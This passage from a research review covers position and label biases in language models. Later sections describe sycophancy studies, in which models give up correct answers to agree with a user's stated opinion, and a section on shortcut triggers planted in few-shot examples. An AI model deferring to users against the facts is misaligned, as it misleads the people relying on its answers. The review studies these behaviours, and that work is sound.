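which is largest near x = t / (exp(m) − 1). With m = 0.1, the peak is about 114 tokens back in a 12-layer model and 228 tokens back in a 24-layer one. With m = 0.5, it is only 37 tokens back in the deeper model. Rotary encoding, now the more common type, rotates the vectors that attention heads compare by an angle that depends on position. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues it also favours nearby tokens, but much more weakly. In Chowdhury's untrained model, removing it left the U-shape almost unchanged.

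*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines all three forces and tests the result on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The researchers estimated how much each layer relied on attention compared with the running total, then predicted the influence of every token in a 256-token prompt. To match the measured profile, the predicted influence had to move by an average of 9% of the prompt's length, compared with 62% for a calculation without residual connections. Many of the measured profiles were U-shaped, so the tendency does not disappear in large models. The researchers leave open how far this tendency explains wrong answers.

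### What happens inside trained models

The causal mask also gives a model information about position. In *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that some of the numbers in a token's internal state rise or fall steadily from the start of the prompt to the end. They found such numbers in most layers, even in models whose position encoding covers only relative distance.

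To compare the mask with the encoding, they had Mistral-7B look up a value in a list of key-value pairs. When they changed the mask so that the target pair could draw only on itself, accuracy in the middle of the list rose almost to its level at the start. Giving the target pair the position number of the last pair helped less. This is evidence that the mask contributes to retrieval errors as well as to sensitivity.

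Yu and colleagues then shrank one of the numbers that carry position when the model computed attention for the last token of the prompt. In a test with 20 documents, this raised the average accuracy of Llama-2-7B's chat model from 31.3% to 40.6%. But the gap in accuracy between its best and worst positions grew from 14.4 to 18.2 points, because accuracy rose most when the relevant document was last. The gap narrowed clearly only in the two Vicuna models. An increase in average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a method has reduced position bias.

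Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, examined each layer of four models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window along a text, so that the same words passed through every position, and estimated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction through each layer. With no positional preference, the last two positions would account for 20% of a layer's total contribution. They accounted for 30 to 40% in early layers and nearly 100% in the final one. The share of the first two positions shrank with depth, from over 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo to under 15% in most layers.

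This need not contradict the finding that depth strengthens primacy, because the two analyses trace different things. Wu and colleagues follow the original first token through all the layers. Rahimi and colleagues look at one layer at a time, and by the later layers the recent positions already hold information from earlier words. The final layer's figure also largely follows from the model's design, because a model computes its next token from the last position alone.

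The profiles stayed almost the same when Rahimi and colleagues shuffled the words of a story (correlations above 0.99). They conclude that the bias is intrinsic to the architecture. The shuffling rules out the meaning of the text as the cause, but all four models were already pretrained and could have learned the profile during pretraining.

Training data can affect which positions a model favours. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the matching item among eight. When the answers were evenly distributed in the training data, deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly. The U-shape appeared only when the training answers were always first or last.

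### "Lost in the Middle" in 2023

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made this bias widely known in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question that someone had typed into Google, along with 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were distractors, chosen as the most relevant passages without it. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the passage with the answer moved from the best position to the worst. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

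Liu and colleagues found a U-shaped accuracy curve in the base model MPT-30B as well as in its instruction-tuned version. They had suspected that instruction tuning caused the curve, because its training examples usually put the instructions first. Tuning raised accuracy at every position and reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. In Llama-2, the 7B models favoured only the end of the prompt, while the 13B and 70B models favoured both ends, with or without post-training. Post-training slightly reduced the bias at 13B and hardly changed it at 70B.

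In Llama-2, then, increasing the model's size added a preference for the start of the prompt. All three sizes have a causal mask and residual connections, so the architecture alone cannot explain the difference. That difference may also be less sharp than it appears. Yu and colleagues found that the 7B chat model scored higher on the 20-document test with the relevant document first (32.4%) or last (38.2%) than with it fifth (23.8%).

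Another comparison by Liu and colleagues fits the explanation based on the mask. Flan-UL2 reads its input with an encoder, in which every token can draw on both earlier and later tokens. When prompts were no longer than those it was trained on, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions. The U-shape appeared in longer prompts.

### Twenty documents in 2026

Li and colleagues, whose four-option results appear in the previous section, also ran a test with 20 documents. They put the relevant document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last, and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. The spread is again a model's highest accuracy minus its lowest. The models answered without their built-in reasoning modes.

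| Model | Average | Arabic | Chinese | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
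| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The average spread falls from 8.0 points in the smallest model to 2.2 in GPT-5.2, but most of the decline comes between 1.7B and 8B parameters. The far larger DeepSeek-V4 has the same average as Qwen3-8B. In Arabic, both DeepSeek models have nearly as large a spread as the 1.7B model.

Chance alone produces some spread between positions. If a tenth of a model's answers changed at random between any two positions, the highest and lowest of five scores on the same 500 questions would differ by about 2.3 points on average. GPT-5.2's results and most of the English results for models above 8B are therefore compatible with no position bias. However, Li and colleagues saw U-shaped curves for most models, and random variation would not produce that shape so consistently.

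These spreads are far smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 20 points, but the newer test is also easier. Li and colleagues filled the prompt with random documents from the same dataset, while Liu and colleagues chose distractors that closely matched the question. A random document is seldom easy to confuse with the right one, so the right document probably stands out enough to hide a position bias.

### From five candidates to 160

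In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the one correct item from numbered lists of 5 to 160 candidates. The tasks included finding the passage relevant to a question and the diagnosis that fits a patient. The correct items were spread evenly over the list positions, but as the lists grew, the models chose early candidates more often.

| Model | Diagnoses: choices in first fifth of 160 | Passages: accuracy with 5 and 160 | Passages: margin per token with 5 and 160 |
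|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 69% | 88.0%, 28.7% | 0.75, −0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 95.3%, 62.2% | 0.57, −0.10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 99.3%, 91.2% | 1.97, 0.80 |

An unbiased model would choose from the first fifth of the list about 20% of the time. The two small models exceeded this rate by much more than Qwen3-30B did, although the 8B model was more biased than the 3.8B one. Three models from three families can't establish how the bias changes with size.

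Candidates at the start of a list normally have the lowest numbers, so a preference for small numbers could look like a preference for the start. Lin and colleagues therefore numbered the list in descending order. The drift towards the start remained in all three tasks where they tried this, so it depends mainly on the candidates' order.

The margin in the table is the correct answer's average lead over its strongest rival, in log-probability per token of the reply. It shrank in all three models and became negative in the smaller two. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to falling confidence in the correct answer, because its score dropped while the best rival's stayed fairly stable. But probabilities must sum to one, so extra candidates lower the correct answer's probability even if its logit stays the same. The smaller lead is therefore solid evidence that the choice became harder,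 but weaker evidence about whether the model's preference for the correct answer or for its rival changed.

A longer list also makes the prompt longer, which could explain the losses. To test this, Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of filler, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by at most 8.5 points on the diagnoses and not at all on the passages. However, the filler included a statement that it was irrelevant, so it was easy to ignore. A second test, which made the wrong options longer, is more convincing. It increased the prompt with 160 candidates from about 13,000 to 20,000 tokens but did not consistently reproduce the losses from adding candidates.

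The drift is also hard to derive from attention. With 80 passages, Phi-4-mini attended most to the later candidates but still chose early ones. Lin and colleagues inserted the correct answer at different places among fixed distractors and found that the later it came, the more often the model kept the distractor it had preferred before the insertion. So theories about which tokens influence a prediction are not enough to determine which candidate a model will choose. The same architecture can produce a U-shape when a model looks for a fact and a preference for the start when it compares candidates.

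### A bias that fades on one task and returns on another

Qwen3-30B had a spread of 2.3 points with 20 English documents, which could be due to chance. With 160 diagnoses, 46% of its choices came from the first fifth of the list. So a test with four options or twenty easy documents can show almost no position bias in a model that is strongly biased on a larger task.

List length is not the only factor. With 160 passages, Qwen3-30B was right 91.2% of the time. Since the correct passages were evenly distributed, at most about 29% of its choices could have been in the first fifth of the list, even if all its errors were there. The list was as long as in the diagnosis task, but the choice was easier for the model. This fits the threshold account, in which having many competing options and asking hard questions both reveal a preference by shrinking the margin.

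None of these studies measured in log-odds how much an early or late position shifts a model's choice at equal margins, so they can't show whether the effect weakens with size. In larger models, it may only be visible on harder tasks. GPT-5.4 identified the right diagnosis 98.5% of the time among 5 candidates, 77.5% among 160 and 49.0% among 640. These accuracy figures don't show where in the list its wrong choices were, but about half of its answers were wrong at 640 candidates, so a position preference could have influenced many of them even if a four-option test would miss it.

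## Following the labels of the examples in a prompt

A model can favour a label because it is common or recent among the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) described these preferences in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. In their main test, a version with 2.7 billion parameters read four labelled sentences from film reviews and classified a fifth as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the examples could move its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

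They traced this instability to three biases. One, majority-label bias, made the model predict a label far more often when that label was more common among the examples, although the test contained equal numbers of each label. The bias also affected factual questions, such as where a person was born. About 50% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only 25% of the correct answers did.

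Recency bias favoured the labels nearest the end of the prompt and could outweigh the majority label. After three positive examples and a final negative one, the model classified nearly 90% of the test sentences as negative. The third bias, common-token bias, comes from pretraining, not the examples. When the model sorted texts split evenly among 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it generally favoured topics whose names are common on the web.

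Together, the biases mostly shifted all of a model's answers in one direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many sentences a high probability of being positive. Requiring a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5 before calling a sentence positive would have made it 94% accurate. The model could distinguish positive from negative sentences, but the prompt had added roughly the same amount to the log-odds of "positive" for every sentence.

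### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues estimate this shift by giving the model an input with no content. Their method, contextual calibration, has four steps:

1. Keep the instructions and examples, but replace the test input with a text such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label, rescaled so that the labels sum to one. The researchers averaged the results for "N/A", a mask marker and an empty input.
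3. Run the real test input and divide each label's probability by its probability for the empty content.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

In this invented example, the correction changes the answer:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Input without content | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real test input | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After division | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.39 | 0.61 |

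The log-odds of "positive" over "negative" are 0.85 with the prompt alone and 0.41 with the real input. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.44, which favours "negative". PriDe makes the same kind of correction for answer letters, but it estimates the prior from real questions.

The gains from calibration roughly indicate how the bias changed with size. With four examples, calibration raised accuracy on six classification tasks by an average of 14.6 points in the 2.7B model and 9.1 points in the 175B model. On film reviews, the small model rose from 59.1% to 79.9%, while the large one rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%. On news topics, however, the large model gained 25 points. With scale, the bias had nearly stopped hurting accuracy on film reviews, but it still lowered accuracy substantially on news topics. Like flip rates, these gains depend on the margins as well as on the bias.

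### Why frequent and recent labels attract attention

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, looked for the source of both biases in two base models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. They used the labels "foo" and "bar" so the models had to rely on the examples. In each model they found six attention heads that supported "foo" and six that supported "bar". Switching off the six heads that supported the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

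An attention head compares the place where the model must answer with each earlier place in the prompt. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and the head copies information from each place in proportion to its weight. According to Yu and Ananiadou, the scores in these heads mainly reflect how closely the new sentence resembles each example, and the copied information is the example's label.

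This would produce majority-label bias without any separate mechanism for counting. If a new sentence resembles three positive examples and one negative example equally, each receives a quarter of the attention, so "positive" receives 0.75 in total. Recency bias arises if position also affects the scores. If each example receives twice the weight of the one before it, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15, so a final negative example receives 0.53 and the three positive ones together receive 0.47. These weights are invented, but they show how one recent label can outweigh three earlier ones, as in GPT-3.

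Removing a "foo" example reduced the total attention to "foo" labels and increased the attention to "bar", as this account predicts. This is weak evidence, because softmax weights must sum to one, which almost guarantees the result. Yu and Ananiadou's interventions are a better test. Strengthening the information from the rarer label reduced the accuracy changes caused by unbalanced examples by 29% in Llama and 15% in GPT-J. Removing the effect of position from the twelve heads reduced the variation in accuracy between example orders by 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J.

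Most of each bias therefore remained. The first intervention would help the rarer label even if the bias arose elsewhere in the model. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that earlier layers also contribute to the recency bias, because the final position has gathered more information from nearby examples before these heads act.

### Effects of size and instruction tuning

The developers of Salamandra tested majority-label bias on film reviews, using every unbalanced arrangement of four examples. They measured it with Cramér's V, which is 0 if a model's predictions are unrelated to the majority label and 1 if they always match it. When positive and negative majorities are equally common, and so are positive and negative predictions, V equals the difference between the share of positive predictions after mostly positive examples and the share after mostly negative ones.

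| Salamandra model | Majority-label effect (V) |
|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.33 |
| 7B base | 0.12 |
| 2B instruct | 0.04 |
| 7B instruct | 0.01 |

The effect fell with both size and instruction tuning. Tuning the 2B model reduced it more than switching to the 7B base model did, as was also the case for primacy in these models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* interprets the drop as lower reliance on the bias, but better accuracy could again explain part of it.

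In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) compared base and instruct versions of five models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on a wider set of 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They measured in two ways any systematic preference for a label, whether it came from the examples, the label's name or pretraining.

The first measure, relative standard deviation (RSD), compares accuracy across the correct labels:

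RSD = standard deviation of the accuracy for each label / overall accuracy.

The second, BiasScore, uses probabilities. It averages the model's probability for each label over inputs with each correct label in equal proportion, then measures how far the averages lie from an even split:

BiasScore = ½ × sum over labels of |average probability − 1/number of labels|.

The two measures often disagreed. In Llama-2, RSD fell with size, tuning and more examples, while BiasScore was usually higher after tuning and did not improve with size in most settings. An invented yes/no task shows how this can happen. Model 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 when the correct answer is "yes" and 0.51 when it is "no", so it always answers "yes". Model 2 always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 and is right on 95% of the "yes" questions and 75% of the "no" questions.

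| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when "yes" is correct | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy when "no" is correct | 0% | 75% |
| RSD | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Average probability of "yes" | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| BiasScore | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Model 1 answers "yes" to everything, but by such small margins that its average probabilities are almost even. Model 2 makes far fewer one-sided errors, but it assigns them high probability, which raises its BiasScore. BiasScore can therefore rise after tuning even when the answers become less biased. RSD is closer to the flip rates in earlier sections because it depends only on which answer has the highest probability.

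Much of the bias remained even when measured by RSD. With at most two examples, every Llama-2 model had an RSD of 0.6 or more, and the base models were around 0.9. With eight examples, RSD was still about 0.4. On a two-label task with 70% overall accuracy, an RSD of 0.4 means 98% accuracy for one label and 42% for the other. The Llama-2 chat models' lower RSDs may also partly reflect familiarity with the test collection, which overlapped with their tuning data.

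Contextual calibration made the tuned models substantially more biased. Reif and Schwartz suggest that inputs such as "N/A", which the method uses to estimate bias, are too unlike the text these models saw in tuning. They instead estimated the bias by removing each example from the prompt in turn and using it as the test input. With eight or more examples, this leave-one-out method reduced bias more than the other calibration methods, although considerable differences between labels remained.

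Label imbalance among the examples mattered less than GPT-3's behaviour would suggest. On 197 two-label tasks with eight examples, it had little effect on Llama-2 or Mistral-7B until one label accounted for more than three quarters of the examples. Tuned models were less sensitive to it than base models. But the choice of examples mattered a great deal. Across five sets of examples for each task, the base Llama-2-7B had an average RSD of 0.35 with the least biased sets and 1.10 with the most biased.

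Medical images gave a different pattern. *BiasICL* (2025) tested how well models that read both images and text, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs. The models predicted a condition more often as its share of the examples rose, and the relationship was nearly linear. Hard images probably leave small margins between the possible answers, so even a modest shift can change many predictions. This behaviour would be reasonable if the examples were a random sample of the same patients, because a high share of malignant cases would then be evidence that malignancy was common. The share is misleading when the tester chooses it.

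Examples can also affect a model's preference for options in certain positions. Li and colleagues added five answered questions to the direct English test described earlier. The spread in accuracy between positions rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points in Qwen3-1.7B, which did best when the correct answer was A and worst when it was B. The spread changed by less than 1.5 points in DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2.

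The models between these extremes show no steady trend. Five examples reduced the spread from 7.8 to 3.4 points in Qwen3-32B, but raised it from 8.6 to 19.8 in Qwen3-30B and from 1.6 to 10.1 in the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven mix of letters among the example answers could add to the bias. They did not vary that mix, so the test cannot separate the effect of the letters from other effects of the examples. In earlier results from *Mitigating Boundary Ambiguity and Inherent Bias for Text Classification* (2024), three examples also reduced position bias more in the large models LLaMA-2-70B and Qwen-72B than in smaller ones.

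### When every example has the same label

A modern base model can still fail when the labels of the examples in its prompt are extremely imbalanced. In Liu (2026), *In-Context Fixation*, six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters labelled short descriptions of animals, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as "dog" or "cat". With balanced examples, they labelled 51 to 86% of the dogs correctly. After eight examples all labelled "cat", five of the models labelled at most 1% of the dogs correctly, and Llama-3.2-3B labelled 12% correctly.

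Accuracy fell most in Qwen3-8B, the biggest model, from 86% to zero, mainly because it started with the highest accuracy. Several smaller models also fell to zero, so the test can't show which model the labels influenced most. It does show that scaling up to 8 billion parameters did not remove the problem.

A little variety in the labels made a large difference. Qwen3-8B still recognised 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight examples had the label "cat". This fits Reif and Schwartz's finding that label imbalance matters mostly when it is extreme. Position also mattered in one test, where a single correct "dog" example raised accuracy from zero to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first.

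Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. Four models gave these words 42 to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that the models treat the example labels as a list of permitted answers. Doing so is reasonable, because examples normally show which answers the writer wants. The case where "dog" was a legitimate answer that happened not to appear in the examples is more worrying.

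Further experiments support the role of attention. Liu copied attention outputs from a run with balanced examples into a run with uniform ones. In Pythia-1B, copying them in three of the model's 16 layers restored 98% of the lost probability of "dog". In Llama-3.2-1B, the best three layers restored 42% and the best five restored 89%, so the effect was spread across more layers.

Instruction tuning alone did not keep the two chat models that Liu tested from losing accuracy when every example in the prompt had the same label. With plain-text prompts, their accuracy fell by 52 to 87 points. With its chat template, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a reversed pattern.

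### Counting labels and learning a rule

The results so far give some reason to expect less bias in larger models, but in two studies from 2023, larger models followed misleading examples more. These findings seem to conflict partly because the comparison treats two behaviours as one. A model can favour a label because it is frequent, or it can learn from the examples which inputs receive which label. If half the examples are positive and half are negative, swapping all their labels reverses the rule without changing how often each label appears.

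A calculation with invented numbers shows how these behaviours can change in opposite directions. Suppose the test sentence is positive, and the log-odds of "positive" are the sum of the model's own judgement, an effect for each extra example of a label, and an effect of the rule that the examples demonstrate.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 1.5 | 3 |
| Effect of each extra example | 1.2 | 0.5 |
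| Effect of the rule | 0.5 | 5 |
| One positive and three negative examples, correct labels | 1.5 − 2.4 + 0.5 = −0.4 | 3 − 1 + 5 = 7 |
| Two positive and two negative examples, swapped labels | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The count misleads the small model, which then ignores the swapped labels. The large model withstands the count but adopts the swapped labels.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested the second behaviour in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They gave models 16 examples of each label and swapped a growing share of the labels. They scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% on a two-label task meant that a model was following the swapped ones. The accuracy of small models changed little. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% when every label was swapped. The accuracy of Google's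 PaLM models, which have 8 to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance, even at 175 billion parameters, so size was not the only factor.

A second test replaced meaningful labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which suggests that the small models had depended on the meaning of words such as "positive". A follow-up, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), also found that swapped labels affected larger models more, in both base and chat versions.

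Instruction tuning improved the learning of new labels but made the usual meaning of familiar ones harder to override. Flan-PaLM, the tuned version of PaLM, was better than the base model at learning what "foo" and "bar" meant, with an advantage of 9.6% at 8 billion parameters. But when examples swapped the labels "positive" and "negative", no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell clearly below chance.

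This result depends on the tuning data. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) tuned models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels. At every size, these models followed swapped labels much better than ordinary instruction-tuned models did, although their tuning data contained no swapped labels. Ordinary instruction tuning also doesn't always prevent models from following swapped labels, since text-davinci-002, which did follow them, belonged to OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family.

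More recent tests weaken the idea that only very large models can adopt swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Eight swapped examples reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews from 90.4% to 47.4%, so the model followed the swapped labels on slightly more than half of the sentences. With one swapped example, its accuracy on sentiment tasks fell by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

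Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that small models cannot override the meaning of labels, citing an "override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that are both correct and in agreement with the swapped label, which is impossible on these tasks, so any model would score zero. The accuracy figures show that the models partly adopted the swapped labels. The prompts also contained at most eight examples, compared with 32 for a two-label task in the 2023 study, and a longer prompt might have taught the rule more fully.

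Whether a model learns swapped labels also depends on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers transformers, models that carry information forward in a running state, and hybrids of the two. On tasks where the answer depends on the accompanying text, all of them learned swapped labels from the examples, including models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. Swapped labels may be easier to learn when they conflict less with what the model already knows.

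Adopting swapped labels isn't necessarily a shallow heuristic, because a user who consistently labels good reviews "negative" may want the model to use that convention. The same skill becomes a weakness when the examples contain a pattern the user did not intend.

### Planted shortcuts

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted such a pattern. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label. The examples then supported two rules, one based on their meaning and the other on the trigger. To find out which rule a model used, they added the trigger to test sentences with a different label.

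They report that larger models relied on the trigger more. The table shows their results for Meta's OPT models, averaged over four datasets, three of reviews and one of offensive language.

| Model | Accuracy without trigger | Drop with word, points | Drop with sentence, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
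| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The averages support the claim only weakly. When the trigger was the word, the drop in accuracy was clearly larger only in the 13B model. When it was the sentence, the drop was nearly the same at every size, and on product reviews it was smallest in the 13B model. The 13B model also started with higher accuracy, so it had further to fall. The researchers also found a larger drop in the bigger of two GPT-2 models, but the smaller one's accuracy was already at about chance without a trigger.

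The drops do show that the triggers worked. The triggers had not simply made the prompts harder to use, because adding them only to the examples changed the OPT models' accuracy on ordinary test sentences by less than 5 points.

In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example reduced accuracy more than a trigger in four, which suggests that the models may have been copying labels instead of learning a rule. Models learning a rule should have learned it at least as well from four examples as from one. But if attention depends on resemblance, as Yu and Ananiadou propose, a test sentence with the trigger will closely match the single example that also has it, and the model may copy that example's label.

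Gupta and colleagues' more recent test with the word "squares" is closer to a learned pattern, because the word appears with the favoured letter in every example. But the base and instruct pairs compared earlier all have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they can't show a trend with size. The evidence that larger models adopt new labelling rules more readily is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rely more on planted triggers.

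## Deferring to a stated opinion in small and large models

Early research on sycophancy suggested that larger models defer more to a user's stated opinion. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, a user introduced herself as a language-processing researcher, gave her view on a debate in her field, and asked whether the model agreed with a claim about it. Larger models more often gave the answer that matched the user's view.

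Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, note that RLHF did not reduce deference to a user's stated opinion in Anthropic's models and sometimes increased it. They asked Google's PaLM models the same kinds of questions, on language processing, philosophy and politics. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8B to the 62B base model, and another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Instruction tuning the 8B model raised agreement by 26.0%, more than either increase in scale.

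Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason for the effect of size, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. For example, if a user disagrees that a field is "on the wrong track", the model must connect this to the option "Disagree". A small model that failed to do so would match the user only by chance, even if it had a strong tendency to agree. The rise with size could therefore partly reflect better comprehension rather than a stronger tendency to agree.

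*OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (nostalgebraist, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on the language-processing questions and found no rise in deference with size among the base models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 matched the user's opinion 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. An OpenAI employee reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. If that model already shares half the users' views, it switches sides on only about 13% of the questions where they disagree. Two of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did follow the user's opinion, but the earlier text-davinci-001 followed it much less.

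Readers of the post suggested several explanations for the conflict with Anthropic's results. A co-author of the 2022 paper pointed out that nostalgebraist averaged the probability of the matching answer, while the paper reported how often that answer was the more probable one. Another reader noticed that the prompts ended differently. Nostalgebraist repeated the tests with the other statistic and the other ending and got similar results, so neither difference explains the conflict. A third reader wondered whether Anthropic's model with "0 steps" of RLHF had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but also noted wording in the paper that suggests it was a true base model.

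Agreement with a stated opinion grew with size in the PaLM base models but not in OpenAI's. Differences in pretraining data could explain the conflict, but none of these researchers varied the data while holding size constant. The conflict concerns matters of opinion; on questions with a right answer, Yao and colleagues found some deference in every base model they tested.

### Opinions and known answers

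Agreement on a matter of opinion is hard to judge, because there is no correct answer and users may reasonably want advice that fits their own values. Questions with known answers provide a clearer test. If a model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly after a user's comment, it has become less accurate.

Wei and colleagues tested deference to a stated opinion with 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without a user's opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the false sum, models of every size tended to agree too. On most of these questions, the cue must therefore have moved the log-odds (the push) by more than the model's lead for its own answer (the margin). Accuracy near 100% without the opinion shows only that the margins were positive, so the test can't show how the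 push or the margin changed with size. The prompt also combined an opinion with a claim to expertise, which could have made the push unusually large.

The researchers then trained the models for another 1,000 steps on a mixture that included statements whose truth did not depend on the user's opinion. They left out statements that a model could not classify correctly by itself, since those could teach it to answer at random. Afterwards, the larger models rejected nearly all the false sums whatever the user thought, but the 8B model began agreeing with all of them. On matters of opinion, agreement with the user fell by only 4.7 to 10.0%.

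Later studies using questions with known answers found no consistent effect of model size. De Marez and colleagues cite two studies in which larger or more accurate models resisted pressure better, one in which larger Llama-2 chat models were easier to mislead with explanations, and one with no clear trend. These studies used different models, questions and kinds of pressure, so their results are hard to compare.

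### A test of 56 models with 13 kinds of pressure

De Marez and colleagues varied model size, tuning and type of pressure in one experiment. They tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters from six families: OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. Each prompt contained a factual question, the correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. They tested both orders of the two answers and averaged the log-odds, which removes a simple preference for the first or second position.

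The models reliably knew the answers to most questions that passed the knowledge checks described earlier, with a median of 19 correct free-form attempts out of 20. The researchers then added each of 13 manipulations, eight of which endorsed the wrong answer, to the prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 0.55 |
| A random person endorses it | 0.46 |
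| The user offers a reward for it | 0.33 |
| Most people endorse it | 0.21 |
| The user believes it, at four levels from very unsure to very sure | 0.17, 0.24, 0.34, 0.47 |
| Five controls that endorse no answer | below 0.01 each |

In four of the controls, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor but supported neither answer. The last control offered a reward without naming an answer. These additions almost never changed the answer, so the flips depended on the user endorsing a particular option. A user's claim to be a professor can still matter when the user also states an opinion, as in the test with false sums.

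The order of the manipulations was similar in most models, with a median rank correlation of 0.93 between a single model's order and the overall order. The flip rates are averages over many small models, so they are not estimates for a current commercial model.

### Small tuned models can be easier to mislead

De Marez and colleagues compared models by their worst-case flip rate, which is a model's flip rate under the manipulation that misled it most. In 17 of 23 pairs of base and instruct models matched by family and size, the instruct model had the lower worst-case rate. It had the higher rate in the other six pairs, five of which had at most 4 billion parameters. The sixth was Qwen3-14B.

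Above 7 billion parameters, statistical tests consistently showed an advantage for the tuned models. Below that size, they showed no reliable difference, but tuning typically lowered the worst-case flip rate by 9 percentage points when it helped and raised it by 42 points when it did harm. An average effect would hide this risk. The 7B boundary is the middle of the sample, not a measured threshold, and in four of the six families the effect of tuning rose and fell as model size increased.

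A regression on model size, tuning and model family explained about 59% of the variation in worst-case flip rates (interval 39 to 78%). Size and its interaction with tuning accounted for roughly 63% of the explained variation, and an effect of tuning that was constant across sizes accounted for about 15%.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that larger models switch to a user's wrong opinion less often. Still, every model was least accurate when the user gave a wrong opinion and most accurate when the user gave a correct one. Larger models' confidence also tended to rise more after the user gave an opinion, even when they abandoned a correct answer, so high confidence at that point is poor evidence that a model resisted the opinion.

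### What tuning does to the margin and the push

On questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without pressure, the flip rate fell from 23.3% in the base models to 16.3% in the tuned ones. This 7.0-point fall is fairly certain for these models, since resampling the questions gives an interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points. It does not reliably predict the change for a new pair of models, because the direction of the effect depends on model size.

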